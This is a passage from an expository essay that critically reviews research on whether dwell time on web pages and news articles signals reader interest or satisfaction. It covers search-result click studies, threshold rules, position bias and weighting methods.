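Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in dwell time that a straight-line relationship with page length accounts for, which was about 36% for politics but only 6% for technology. People may have read political articles to the end more often. But the researchers included pictures when they measured page length, and a large photograph lengthens a page without adding anything to read. Pictures may therefore partly explain the low correlations in some categories.

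Seki and Yoshida also questioned the assumption that a short visit means a dissatisfied reader. A headline announcing who won a mayoral election may contain nearly all the news, and someone who opens an article to see a musician's photograph at full size needs only a moment. One of the authors examined 321 pages with very short dwell times and answered four yes-or-no questions about each:

| Question | Yes | Share |
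|---|---|---|
| Does the title contain enough information? | 253 | 79% |
| Does the title match the article? | 246 | 77% |
| Does the title bring a photograph to mind? | 273 | 85% |
| Does the article contain a suitable photograph? | 209 | 65% |

The authors conclude that about two-thirds of the pages got a "yes", and that readers may have been satisfied despite their short visits. The published totals show that at least 178 pages, or 55%, had an informative title that matched the article, because at most 143 pages could have failed one or both of the first two questions. The totals do not show how many pages got a "yes" to every question.

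One person's judgement can show that short visits have plausible explanations other than disappointment, but not how common those explanations are. The judge was testing their own hypothesis, and nobody else rated the pages. The Gunosy study also had no comparison group. If the author had asked the same questions about pages with long visits, two-thirds of those might have passed as well, and the result would not distinguish short visits from long ones. Nobody asked the readers either, and they may have found an article dull even if it had an accurate headline and a good photograph.

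## Do longer visits mean satisfied users?

To find out whether people who stay longer are more satisfied, several groups of researchers timed readers and asked them to judge what they had read. Some found a clear relationship between time and judgement, while others found almost none.

### Ratings of news and web pages

Morita and Shinoda timed eight Usenet readers over six weeks and compared the times with the readers' ratings. Oard and Kim describe the result as a strong positive correlation. Morita and Shinoda also simulated a filter that treated every message read for more than 20 seconds as relevant. It had better precision (the share of selected messages that were relevant) and recall (the share of relevant messages that it selected) than a filter based on the messages readers had rated as relevant.

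That study had only eight readers, who were told to do nothing but read. In the GroupLens trial, where volunteers read as they usually did, Konstan and colleagues found that people spent longer on articles they rated highly, regardless of the articles' length. Length matters here because readers might have preferred long articles, which also take longer to read.

They found that reading time predicted ratings nearly as well as earlier ratings did, but predictions based on earlier ratings were not very accurate either. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.62 in a humour group and 0.55 in a group for Linux developers, but only 0.33 in a recipe group, where reading time could nearly match earlier ratings and still predict poorly.

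*Implicit Interest Indicators* (Claypool, Le and colleagues, 2001) studied ordinary web pages rather than newsgroups. More than 80 people visited over 2,500 pages in a browser built to record time, scrolling and mouse activity. According to Brown and Claypool's *Curious Browsers*, the browser ran for about two weeks on some 40 computers in two university labs. The researchers told people to browse as they liked, without revealing the purpose. Whenever someone left a page, the browser prompted them to rate it from 1 to 5, and people rated 80% of the pages.

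| Rating | Share of rated pages | Median time on page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 13.4 s |
| 2 | 16% | 18.0 s |
| 3 | 27% | 21.2 s |
| 4 | 23% | 24.4 s |
| 5 | 22% | 26.8 s |

The median visit to a page with the highest rating was twice as long as the median visit to one with the lowest. (One chart in the slides labels 1 as the most interesting and 5 as the least. This is probably a slip, because the researchers present time as a sign of interest.)

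Brown and Claypool also estimate that time predicts interest with about 70% accuracy, but they counted a prediction as wrong only if it missed the rating by more than two points. On a five-point scale, a program that always guessed 3 would never miss by more than two, so it would score 100%. If they meant two points or more, the same program would be right for ratings of 2, 3 and 4, which made up 66% of the rated pages. Either way, the 70% figure is no evidence that time predicts an individual rating well. The medians are better evidence, but only of a difference between groups of visits.

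The group then ran a second experiment, with about 80 people and 1,000 pages, in which horizontal mouse movement was a statistically significant sign of interest but time on the page was not. This experiment had fewer pages and used a different statistical method, so it doesn't overturn the first, but it suggests that the relationship between time and interest is too weak to appear reliably in a sample of this size.

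Time on a page includes time when people are not looking at it, which makes the measurement less exact. *Implicit Indicators for Interesting Web Pages*, a 2005 study that checked whether users were looking at the monitor, reports that time on a page was related to interest whether or not the researchers took attention into account.

### Satisfaction with search results

Interest in a page is not quite the same as satisfaction with a search. For *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search*, Fox, Karnawat and colleagues (2005) gave 146 Microsoft employees a browser that recorded their behaviour and asked how satisfied they were with the results they visited while searching at work. The employees rated 3,659 page visits as satisfying, partly satisfying or dissatisfying.

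Users were satisfied with 39% of the pages they clicked, so a search engine that treated every click as a success would have been right 39% of the time. The researchers then trained a model on 19 measures of behaviour. When it predicted that a visit was satisfying, it was right 70% of the time. A model that used only the time on the page and the exit type (how the visit ended, such as by going back to the results or closing the browser) was right 66% of the time.

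The other 17 measures therefore added only four percentage points. This is a good reason to combine time with exit type, but it doesn't show how well time alone predicts satisfaction. The share of "satisfied" predictions that were correct also doesn't measure how many satisfying visits the model missed.

One of their models was a decision tree, which sorts visits through a series of tests, such as whether the visit lasted longer than a certain number of seconds. The result of each test determines the next one, and the final groups are called leaves. In one leaf, 88% of visits were satisfying, compared with 39% overall. In another, 73.4% were dissatisfying, compared with at most 61% overall. A search engine could classify visits in either leaf with fair confidence. But these are two selected leaves, and the tree's predictions were less certain for other visits.

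The paper's average visit times appear to be printed in reverse order. They are given as 108 seconds for satisfying visits, 244 for partly satisfying ones and 658 for dissatisfying ones, which would mean that people stayed six times as long on pages that disappointed them. The paper's own text contradicts this. Even with the order corrected, pages that people had left open probably raised the 658-second (11-minute) mean considerably.

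### Where the 30-second rule came from

Later papers often credit Fox and colleagues with the 30-second rule, but the cut-offs in their decision tree include 58.4, 27.1 and 9.93 seconds. Someone may have rounded 27.1 up to 30, although that is a guess.

Even if one of the tree's cut-offs had been exactly 30 seconds, it would not have justified the 30-second rule. Only the first question in a tree applies to every visit. Each later question applies only to the visits that earlier answers sent down its branch, so at least two of the three cut-offs applied to only some visits. The 30-second rule applies one cut-off to all visits and ignores how they ended, although exit type was one of the two measures in the two-measure model.

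Other studies that used people's own judgements don't support a 30-second threshold either. Morita and Shinoda used 20 seconds for Usenet messages, and Kim, Teevan and Craswell arrived at 87 seconds for web search. In Brown and Claypool's table, the median time is below 30 seconds at every rating, so a 30-second threshold would exclude more than half of the visits to the pages people found most interesting.

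The 30-second rule survives partly because it is convenient. Jiang, He and Allan (2017) collected detailed judgements from searchers for *Comparing In Situ and Multidimensional Relevance Judgments*, but when they needed to identify satisfying clicks from behaviour alone, they used visits of more than 30 seconds. A common cut-off makes results easier to compare, but its use isn't evidence that 30 seconds is the right threshold.

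### Studies that found little or no relationship

In *Reading Time, Scrolling and Interaction* (2001), Kelly and Belkin tested whether Morita and Shinoda's result also applied to searching. They analysed records from six volunteers who had each done six searches on assigned topics. The volunteers had to find and save documents covering different aspects of each topic. Kelly and Belkin counted saved documents as relevant and unsaved ones as not relevant.

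The volunteers opened 561 documents and saved 240 of them. They spent an average of 27.6 seconds on the saved documents and 25.6 on the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The most common time was about 10 seconds in both groups, and the two distributions were almost identical.

A sample this small could have missed a real difference. The standard deviations were 26.0 and 23.7 seconds, so the standard error of the difference between the means is about 2.1 seconds. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2 seconds shorter for saved documents to 6 seconds longer. The true range is wider, because this calculation treats the documents as independent although each volunteer contributed about 90 of them. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with anything like the doubling that Claypool's group found.

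The study is weaker in treating saving as a judgement of relevance, for two reasons. First, saving a document stopped the timer. If someone saved a document after 15 seconds and then read it for another minute, only the 15 seconds would be recorded. The recorded time on relevant documents was therefore closer to the time people took to decide than to the time they spent reading. Second, a volunteer might not save a relevant document if it repeated an aspect they had already covered. Both problems would tend to hide a relationship between time and relevance.

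Kelly and Belkin point out that the volunteers also worked under a time limit on unfamiliar topics. The Usenet readers had chosen their newsgroups and could spend longer on whatever they liked.

Three years later, Kelly and Belkin, in *Display Time as Implicit Feedback*, avoided most of these problems by studying people's own searches. They gave seven doctoral students new laptops with logging software and followed them for fourteen weeks. Once a week, each student sorted pages from the previous week by the task they had been working on and rated each page's usefulness on a seven-point scale. The students rated 4,845 pages in total.

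The logging software sometimes shut itself down, leaving only times from a proxy server, a computer that handled the laptops' page requests. The correlation between the two sets of times was 0.013, practically zero, for 2,776 pages that had both. Kelly and Belkin therefore discarded the proxy times and kept only the laptops' times, which covered 58% of the data. Studies that record times differently may disagree for this reason alone.

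Display time was significantly related to usefulness for only one of the seven students, who spent longer on pages rated 6 or 7 than on pages rated 1. For five students, display time differed by task. Kelly and Belkin concluded that average display time was unlikely to work as a measure of usefulness, whether for a group or for one person without regard to context.

Seven people are too few to show how common such a relationship is, and Kelly and Belkin did not claim otherwise. Some students' ratings also varied too little to leave much to predict. For two students, the standard deviation was 0.8 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 2.4 for the student whose times were related to usefulness. But low variation cannot explain every negative result, because another student had more than 400 timed pages and a standard deviation of 2.0, which should have been enough to detect a moderate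 relationship.

### Why the results differ

The studies asked people for different judgements in different situations.

| Study | What people were doing | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Morita and Shinoda | Reading newsgroups | Interest in a message |
| Konstan and colleagues | Reading newsgroups | Whether they wanted more like it |
| Claypool and colleagues | Browsing freely in a lab | Interest in a page |
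| Fox and colleagues | Searching at work | Satisfaction with a result |
| Kelly and Belkin (2001) | Searching set topics against the clock | Whether to save a document |
| Kelly and Belkin (2004) | Their usual searching and browsing | Usefulness for a task, up to a week later |

Someone reading out of interest has a reason to stop when they lose it. Konstan and colleagues found that users generally wanted only 5 to 30% of the articles in a typical newsgroup and could dismiss an unwanted one in a few seconds. In such a collection, the time spent on an article mostly shows whether someone dismissed it or read it.

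Searchers may have to read much of a document before they can tell it is irrelevant, and they may leave a relevant one as soon as they find the fact they need. Both effects bring the average times for relevant and irrelevant documents closer together, which could explain why the volunteers in Kelly and Belkin's 2001 study spent about as long on documents they rejected as on those they saved.

Jiang and colleagues' experiment shows how much the answer depends on which judgement of satisfaction is used, because they collected several judgements of the same visits. They had 28 students at two American universities each do four ten-minute searches. Whenever students returned from a page to the search results, they had to answer questions about the page before continuing. After each search, they went back over the pages and judged them again more carefully. The researchers subtracted the time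 spent answering questions and compared the remaining dwell time with the judgements of 727 clicks.

| Judgement of the page | Correlation with the logarithm of dwell time |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.43 |
| Novelty | 0.41 |
| Relevance to the topic | 0.38 |
| Effort spent on the page | 0.36 |
| Reliability | 0.34 |
| Ease of understanding | 0.12 |

With a correlation of 0.43, longer visits are more useful on average, but there are many exceptions. Time accounts for only about 18% of the variation in usefulness (0.43 squared).

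When dwell time was measured in plain seconds instead of on a logarithmic scale, its correlation with usefulness was only 0.34. A logarithm rises by the same amount every time dwell time doubles, so going from 10 to 20 seconds counts as much as going from 100 to 200. The stronger correlation with the logarithm suggests that early seconds carry more information about usefulness than later ones. A system that credits every second equally gives too much weight to very long visits.

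Combining different people's visits can also create a relationship that no individual shows. If one person spends ten seconds on every page and rates them all 2, while another spends forty seconds on every page and rates them all 4, time predicts ratings perfectly in the combined data but can't be used to tell which pages either person preferred. Real users could produce a similar pattern. In Kelly and Belkin's 2004 study, the student who consistently spent longest on pages gave an average rating of 5.1, while the student who consistently spent least gave 4.6.

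When Jiang and colleagues measured each visit against that student's own average time, the correlation with usefulness was 0.36, slightly higher than the 0.34 for plain seconds. The relationship therefore didn't arise because students who read slowly also rated generously. Adjusting for the type of task and the length of the page also made hardly any difference, which is evidence against those two factors being the main reason the relationship is weak, at least for these students and tasks.

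The positive results are therefore credible, but the tendency for longer visits to go with satisfaction is moderate. Kelly and Belkin's results show that it can disappear when people's reasons for opening pages vary enough, or when researchers use a poor measure of whether a page is good.

### Satisfied after seconds, frustrated after minutes

Some of the exceptions are easy to explain. Grinberg told Nieman Lab that many visitors to a sports site had come for the result of a game and did not read the whole article. The score near the top of the page was enough for them. Oard and Kim describe an experiment with journal articles in which every article that people printed was relevant, though they had spent little time on many of them on screen. They had presumably seen enough to know that they wanted a copy, and if they read it later on paper, the computer did not record it.

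A system can distinguish some satisfied short visits from unsatisfied ones if it records what users do as well as how long they stay. For example, it can tell a user who prints an article after ten seconds from one who goes back to the search results after ten seconds. But someone who reads a football score and closes the page leaves much the same record as someone who finds the page useless and gives up.

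In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, time spent on a page rose with the effort it demanded (0.36) almost as much as with its usefulness (0.43). Judgements of effort and usefulness were only weakly related (0.16 in the students' later ratings), so a long visit could mean that the page had helped, that it had been hard work, or both.

Dwell time was moderately related to how useful a page was, but barely related to how easy it was to understand. One possible reason for the weak relationship is that a difficult text slows down people who persist and drives away those who don't, and these effects partly cancel out. This is a serious gap because, when the researchers analysed whole searches, the students were less frustrated if the pages they had visited were useful and easy to understand. Dwell time alone would not show, for example, that the person who spent 55 seconds on a page about aneurysms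 was struggling with it.

Other people's judgements can't fully correct for this. When two students rated the usefulness of the same page, their ratings differed by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, and they gave the same rating only about a quarter of the time. Averaging many people's visits to a page reduces the noise in dwell times, but it also hides cases where the page satisfied one person and frustrated another.

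### Searches that end without a click

Sometimes a searcher gets what they want without visiting any page. Someone who searches for the weather may see the forecast above the list of results and leave without clicking, so there is no dwell time to measure.

Search engines generally treated an abandoned query, one without a click, as a bad sign. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009), Li, Huffman and Tokuda argued that some abandonment was good because the results page had met the person's need without a click or a rephrased query. They estimated that 14.3% of abandoned desktop queries in the United States were probably good, compared with 36% on mobile phones.

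According to lecture slides from UC Irvine (2010), the researchers took samples of abandoned queries from three countries, including 400 desktop and 400 mobile queries from the United States, and removed personal and malformed ones. They then examined the rest by hand to decide whether the results page had answered them. Nobody asked the searchers what they had wanted, so the researchers had to guess.

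A query counted as abandoned only if the person neither clicked nor searched again for 24 hours. This excluded everyone who saw nothing useful and immediately tried different words, a clear sign of a failed search. The share of good abandonment among all queries without a click was therefore probably lower than 14.3% on desktops and 36% on phones.

Seven years later, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues still described good abandonment as a challenge for most measures of satisfaction, because those measures relied on clicks and dwell time (*Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, 2016). The problem was greater on phones, where search companies were trying to answer people's questions on the results page.

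AI-written summaries have since extended this to questions that once required reading a page or two. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it had none. They clicked a link within the summary on only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of those without.

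These figures are consistent with the summaries answering people's questions, but they don't prove it. Pew observed what people did but didn't ask whether they were satisfied. Summaries also appeared more often for long queries and questions, so the two groups of searches already differed, and the summaries may not have caused all of the difference in clicks. People can also leave satisfied with a summary that is wrong.

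Answers on the results page also change how likely a short visit is to be satisfying. Suppose a search engine records 1,000 short visits, 600 by people who quickly found a fact and 400 by people who were disappointed, so 60% of short visits are satisfying. If the results page begins to answer 500 of the 600 factual searches directly, those people no longer click. The log now contains 100 satisfying short visits and 400 disappointing ones, and the share falls to 20%. The pages and the remaining visitors' behavior haven't changed, but a dwell-time cut-off chosen from the old log would now be wrong, and the 500 people who got their answers fastest would have no dwell time.

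## Other causes of long and short visits: task, text, hour and the click

Two people can be equally satisfied with what they read and still stay for very different lengths of time. Someone comparing insurance policies at a desk will take longer than someone checking a train time on a phone, and a slow reader will spend longer on the same page than a fast one. A system that treats longer visits as a sign of better pages will therefore rate some pages higher because of readers' circumstances rather than the pages' quality.

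A designer can record some of these circumstances and correct for them. The click is harder to correct for, because a page that nobody opens has no dwell time.

### The task and the person

Kelly and Belkin found in 2004 that display time differed by task for five of their seven students. In *A Study on the Effects of Personalization and Task Information* (2006), White and Kelly used the same students' logs to test whether a search system would do better with a separate display-time threshold for each task or for each person.

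The system takes words from pages that a person seems to have found relevant and uses them to improve the person's query. White and Kelly sorted the students' browsing into nine kinds of task, such as academic research, shopping and travel. They made a short query from the names each student had given a task, then replayed the student's page visits in order. The program treated a page as relevant if it had stayed on the screen for at least the threshold time. It chose six words from the relevant pages so far, added them to the original query and searched again. White and Kelly used the students' usefulness ratings to determine how many of the results were relevant.

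Each threshold was the median display time in a set of 412 pages that the researchers had put aside. The median across all people and tasks was 11 seconds. For individual combinations of person and task, the thresholds ranged from 1 second, for one student's shopping, to 74 seconds, for another's news and weather.

| Thresholds set by | Range | Mean average precision after 20 rounds, against the single threshold |
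|---|---|---|
| Task | 4 to 29 s | +20% |
| Person | 4 to 49 s | −26% |
| Task and person | 1 to 74 s | −8% |

Mean average precision is higher when relevant pages are nearer the top of the results. Each relevant page in a query's results has a precision, which is the share of pages from the top of the list down to and including that page that are relevant. The query's score is the average of these precisions, and mean average precision is the mean score over all queries.

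Setting thresholds by person gave worse results than ignoring the differences between people. White and Kelly suggest that people doing the same kind of task behave more alike than one person does across several tasks. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the reason, since dividing the 412 pages among seven people leaves more for each threshold than dividing them among nine tasks. A shortage may well explain why thresholds set for each combination of person and task did poorly. The 63 combinations had fewer than seven pages each on average, and where a combination had no pages, the researchers used the person's overall median.

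These percentages are uncertain because few tasks had 20 pages above the threshold. The last round covered only 14 tasks for the task thresholds, 11 for the personal ones and 12 for the single one, so part of the gap could come from which tasks remained. In the first two rounds, when there were at least 25 tasks, the task thresholds did 4% better than the single one and then 12% worse. They were consistently ahead only from the fifth round.

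A pooled median also depends on whose visits are in the log. For academic research, the threshold for all seven students together was 8 seconds, although six of the seven had individual thresholds of 15 seconds or more. The seventh student, whose threshold was 3 seconds, supplied over a third of all the pages in the study.

The students had labelled their own tasks. Few people would do that for a search engine, so it usually has to infer the task from the query and the page.

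### A different threshold for each kind of page

In *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, the study with the 55-second visit to a difficult page about aneurysms, Kim and colleagues tried to replace the 30-second rule with a threshold that varied with the kind of page and query.

They began with the larger set, 104,000 clicks from March 2013 that they had labelled by whether the searcher then reworded the query. They drew equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks and used 91,000 of them to build the model.

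Next, they divided the clicks into segments with shared attributes. Each click had 600 yes-or-no attributes, covering the topics of the query and the page, the type of query, and the page's reading level on a scale of 12 American school grades. The researchers used a decision tree to find combinations of attributes that helped separate satisfied from dissatisfied clicks. They then removed the tree's first question and grew another tree to find combinations the first had missed, repeating this until they found no more. One of the 269 segments contained clicks from business queries to pages at the hardest reading level.

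For each segment, they fitted one curve to the dwell times of the satisfied clicks and another to those of the dissatisfied clicks. Both were gamma distributions, which statisticians often use for waiting times:

f(t) = t^(k−1) · exp(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k).

As in the Weibull distribution, k sets the shape and θ stretches the curve. The mean visit is kθ. If k is 1 or less, the shortest visits are the most common. If k is above 1, the curve peaks at (k − 1)θ. The researchers discarded 56 segments in which a curve fitted badly, leaving 213.

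The threshold is the visit length at which the two curves cross. Any longer length is more common among satisfied clicks than among dissatisfied ones.

| Reading level | Most common length of a dissatisfied visit | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (grade 2) | Close to zero | About 160 s |
| Moderate (grade 6) | About 30 s | About 175 s |
| Difficult (grade 12) | Over 50 s | Over 200 s |

People who gave up on an easy page mostly did so at once, but those who gave up on a difficult page often took most of a minute to see that it was no use. The 30-second rule would count many of those longer visits as satisfied. Topic mattered too. The curves crossed at about 210 seconds when people wanted technical help and opened pages about computer companies, and much earlier when they were shopping.

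These crossing points depend on the sample having equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks, so they don't measure how long people need to be satisfied. Suppose both curves have k = 1, with a mean of 200 seconds for satisfied visits and 100 for dissatisfied ones. The curves cross at 139 seconds, and in a balanced sample, visits shorter than that are more likely to be dissatisfied. But if 82.8% of clicks are satisfied, as in the log that the assessors judged, visits of every length are more likely to be satisfied than not, and no threshold separates the two groups.

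The labels are another weakness. Someone who gives up without searching again counts as satisfied, and someone who finds a good page and then narrows the query may count as dissatisfied. The researchers also identified reworded queries partly by the time between queries. That time includes the visit, so a long visit probably made the next query less likely to count as a rewording. Some of the gap between the curves may therefore come from the labelling rule.

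The final test avoided this problem because it used 3,204 clicks that assessors had judged, half of them satisfied. Most new clicks will not exactly match an existing segment, so the researchers trained another model to estimate the two curves for any page from its length, layout, topic and reading level. They used the curves to calculate eleven features for each click, such as how far its dwell time was from the mean for satisfied clicks, and how much more likely that dwell time was under one curve than under the other.

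| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raw dwell time | 56.8% |
| Raw dwell time and the fitted features | 70.0% |
| Query and page attributes, without time | 73.7% |
| Query and page attributes and raw dwell time | 74.2% |
| Query and page attributes and the fitted features | 80.9% |

A classifier that used only attributes of the query and the page did better than one that used dwell time with the fitted features. Adding the raw number of seconds to the first classifier made no significant difference, but adding the fitted features raised its accuracy by seven points. This suggests that dwell time is useful when a system compares each visit with visits to similar pages.

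That is probably right, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Five of the eleven features describe only the two curves, not the length of the visit. The model estimated those curves partly from the page's length and layout, which the 73.7% classifier didn't have. Some of the seven points may therefore come from knowing more about the page. Kim and colleagues tested the eleven features together, so their results can't show how many.

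### Device, hour and route

The device also affects how long people read. NewsLab, a site about journalism, describes lab studies by Dunaway, Searles and colleagues in which people using phones and tablets spent significantly less time reading news than people using computers. Outside the lab the difference can be small. Chartbeat's *What we thought we knew about mobile readers* reports an average active time per article page of 38 seconds on desktop computers and 34 on mobile devices. The difference is larger for Wikipedia readers who go from article to article in long chains. In *Going Down the Rabbit Hole* (2022), the median time between the first and last page of such a session was 18 minutes 42 seconds on desktop computers, about five minutes more than on mobile devices.

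Outside a lab, though, people choose their device to suit what they are doing. *Why the World Reads Wikipedia* (2018) compared readers' stated reasons for visiting with their logs. Readers with a task for work or school spent longer on the article, used the desktop site more often and were more likely to visit in the afternoon. Those who wanted to check a fact, or to look up something that had come up in conversation, more often used a phone and left sooner. Piccardi and colleagues found that people tended to read about science, technology and business on desktop computers, and about entertainment, medicine and other people's lives on mobile devices. Longer visits on desktop computers are therefore partly due to people using them for work and school tasks.

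The size of the device effect also varies between groups of readers. TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that readers in the Global South spent more time on each Wikipedia page than readers elsewhere, and that the gap was wider on desktop computers. Subtracting a fixed number of seconds from every desktop visit would not make the two groups comparable.

The best figures on visit length by hour of the day come from *Long-Form Reading Shows Signs of Life in Our Mobile News World* (Mitchell, Stocking and Matsa, 2016). The study covered phone visits to 74,840 articles from 30 news sites in September 2015, a total of 117 million reader-article pairs. It measured "engaged time", which stops counting after 5.5 seconds without a scroll, click or tap.

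| Local time | Articles of 1,000 words or more | Shorter articles |
|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. to 10 a.m. | 126 s | 59 s |
| 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. | 117 s | 55 s |
| 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. | 112 s | 53 s |
| 8 p.m. to midnight | 121 s | 55 s |
| Midnight to 4 a.m. | 128 s | 60 s |

The longest average is only about 14% above the shortest for both kinds of article. The day of the week made even less difference. Readers spent 128 seconds on long articles at weekends and 121 on weekdays, with the widest gap in the mornings (137 seconds against 123). Text length mattered far more, with averages rising from 43 seconds for articles of up to 250 words to 270 seconds for those of 5,000 words or more.

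Mitchell and colleagues did not compare the same readers or the same articles at different hours, so the table doesn't show that reading late at night makes anyone read for longer. Only 6% of visitors came between midnight and 4 a.m., and they may have been unusual people or have picked unusual articles. What people read does change over the day. *Curious Rhythms*, by Piccardi, Gerlach and West, found that individual Wikipedia articles had strong daily rhythms of their own, even after the researchers removed the general pattern of day and night. The news data also left out visits shorter than six seconds, so they can't show whether people give up sooner at some hours than at others.

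How people reached an article made more difference than when they read it. Those who followed a link from elsewhere on the same site spent 148 seconds on a long article, compared with 119 for those who came from a search engine and 111 for those from social media. Among social media visitors, those from Twitter spent 133 seconds and those from Facebook 107.

These differences alone can make one article rank above another. Two long articles might each hold visitors from within the site for 148 seconds and visitors from social media for 111. If 80% of the first article's visitors come from social media and the rest from within the site, its average is 118 seconds. With the opposite mix, the second article's average is 141. An editor who compared the averages would prefer the second, though the only difference is where the visitors came from.

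One remedy is to compare each visit with others in similar circumstances. According to the marketing publisher WARC, researchers at Yahoo found that people spent less time per article on phones and tablets than on desktop computers, and least on articles about food or entertainment. They devised a "normalised" dwell time to remove differences due to context. If the typical visit lasts 32 seconds on phones and 40 on desktop computers, a 40-second visit is 25% longer than normal on a phone but normal on a desktop computer. Time spent watching a video needs a similar adjustment for the video's length.

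Such a correction can also remove real differences in interest. If people save the articles they care about most for a larger screen, their desktop visits are longer partly because they are more interested, and dividing by the desktop average removes that difference along with the effect of the screen.

### Time after a click and time per showing

All of these comparisons cover only pages that somebody opened. The averages exclude people who saw a headline and didn't click, which affects how items compare.

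Let p be the probability that a person opens an item when an app shows it to them, and m the mean dwell time of those who open it. An unopened item earns zero seconds, so the expected time per showing is

p × m.

Take two articles in a news app:

| | Article A | Article B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a click | 10% | 30% |
| Mean time after a click | 90 s | 35 s |
| Expected time per showing | 9 s | 10.5 s |

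A is far ahead of B in time after a click but slightly behind in time per showing. An app that ranks articles by time after a click will therefore put them in the opposite order from an app that ranks by time per showing, even if both have the same log.

A and B could be the same article under two headlines. Suppose a plain headline attracts 10 of every 100 people who see it, and they stay for 90 seconds each, or 900 seconds in total. A teasing headline attracts the same 10 people and 20 others, who find the article isn't what they expected and leave after 7.5 seconds each. The total is now 1,050 seconds from 30 readers, which gives B's figures of 35 seconds per click and 10.5 per showing. Time per showing has gone up, although nobody got anything more from the article and 20 people were disappointed.

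Time after a click would reveal the problem with this headline, which is roughly why Facebook began to measure how long people stayed away after following a link. But this measure rewards headlines that put people off. If a forbidding headline deters everyone but the keenest reader in 100, who stays for 200 seconds, the article beats both A and B on time after a click while averaging 2 seconds per showing, and the nine people who would have enjoyed it under the plain headline never open it.

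The same selection may explain the differences between routes in the news data. People who look for a second article on a site have already shown some interest in what it publishes, while a link in a social feed may attract people who are only mildly curious. The averages alone can't separate the effect of readers' interest from the effect of the links' wording.

### Position in the list

Both wording and position influence what people open. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of students using Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often, but clicked the first much more.

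Google might have put the better result first. To check, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students in a second round, and asked judges which of the two summaries looked more promising. The table covers searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

| Judges preferred | Clicks on the first result, normal order | Clicks on the first result, swapped order |
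|---|---|---|
| The first result | 19 of 20 | 15 of 16 |
| The second result | 5 of 7 | 10 of 17 |

Quality clearly mattered, since the first result lost clicks when the second was better, but the first still got most of the clicks. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, because the students seemed to rely on Google's judgement as well as their own. Only 22 students took part in the second round, so the study is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

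What people click also depends on what else is in the list. When the researchers reversed the whole order of results, students clicked on results that the judges rated lower on average. A click can mean that an item was good, or that it was the best of a poor selection near the top of the page.

Joachims and colleagues therefore preferred to interpret clicks as comparisons between results. If someone passes over the second result and clicks the third, they probably thought the third more promising. In the first round of the study, preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges' 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Unlike dwell time, this method provides information about results that people saw and rejected.

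Another method, inverse-probability weighting, tries to estimate what the log would contain if people had seen every item equally often. A person has to see an item before choosing it, so

P(click) = P(seen) × P(click | seen).

If only one person in five sees the results in a certain position, each click there counts as five. Here is how that works for two results that a search engine has shown 1,000 times each:

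| | First position | Sixth position |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a person sees it | 80% | 20% |
| Clicks | 240 | 80 |
| Mean time after a click | 40 s | 40 s |
| Time per showing, unweighted | 9.6 s | 3.2 s |
| Weighted clicks | 240 / 0.8 = 300 | 80 / 0.2 = 400 |
| Time per showing, weighted | 12 s | 16 s |

The sixth result appears to be worth a third as much as the first because of its position, but after weighting it is worth a third more than the first.

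Few search engines can track their users' eyes to estimate the weights. An engine can instead swap results at random in a small share of searches. The same result then appears in two positions, and the difference in how often users click it shows how much position matters.

Even good weights can't help an item that nobody has seen, because there are no clicks to multiply. If 1% of people see an item, a single click counts as 100, and one accidental tap can push the item up the ranking. Engineers often cap the weights to prevent this, but a cap brings back part of the bias the weights were meant to remove.

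Trust bias is another difficulty. The students in Joachims and colleagues' study looked at the top two results about equally often, so weights based on what they saw would be nearly the same for both. The first result would then keep the extra clicks it gets because users trust the ranking. Weights from random swaps capture some of this effect, because they reflect every way position affects clicks, but they don't fully correct for it if trust helps weak results more than strong ones.

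Weighting by the chance of being seen also doesn't show how long people would have stayed on an article they saw but didn't open. An analyst could weight by the chance of a click instead. For article A, each of the 10 readers in every 100 would then count ten times, as if all 100 people had stayed for 90 seconds. That would be correct only if the 90 who didn't open the article were just like the 10 who did, but people open articles because they are interested in them. The analyst can reduce the error by comparing people with similar histories, but can't correct for reasons for clicking that the log doesn't contain.

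Weighting also doesn't show whether a visit satisfied the reader. The 20 people misled by the teasing headline saw it in the same position as everyone else, so their clicks get the same weight as those of satisfied readers.

### Short visits that still show interest

Misleading headlines produce short visits, so an obvious defence is to discard those visits. *Improved Personalized Headline Generation via Denoising Fake Interests from Implicit Feedback* (2025), a paper on writing headlines to suit individual readers, uses dwell time to identify clicks unrelated to a reader's own tastes and treats those clicks as noise.

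In *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest*, Homma, Seki and colleagues (2020) studied two weeks of reading in April 2020 on Gunosy, the Japanese news app from Seki and Yoshida's earlier study. The data covered about 12,000 readers and 3.25 million clicks. Short visits, defined as those of five seconds or less, made up 28.23% of the total. This is a reason for caution about discarding them, since doing so would remove more than a quarter of the evidence about what people choose.

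The researchers first checked whether short visits were spread evenly across subjects. They turned the words of each headline into a point in a space of 300 dimensions, in such a way that articles on similar subjects lay close together. Each reader's position was the average of the articles they had opened. The readers fell into four groups with very different median visits:

| Readers' main subject | Median visit |
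|---|---|
| Pop idols and bikini models | 8.1 s |
| Cooking and lifestyle | 12.9 s |
| Entertainment | 22.2 s |
| Politics and Covid-19 | 26.7 s |

Article length does not explain the pattern. Its correlation with dwell time across all visits was only 0.088, and the cooking articles, which people left quickly, were longer than most. The researchers think that many cooking readers wanted only the pictures. A recommender that ignored visits of five seconds or less would discard a larger share of these readers' choices than of the politics readers'.

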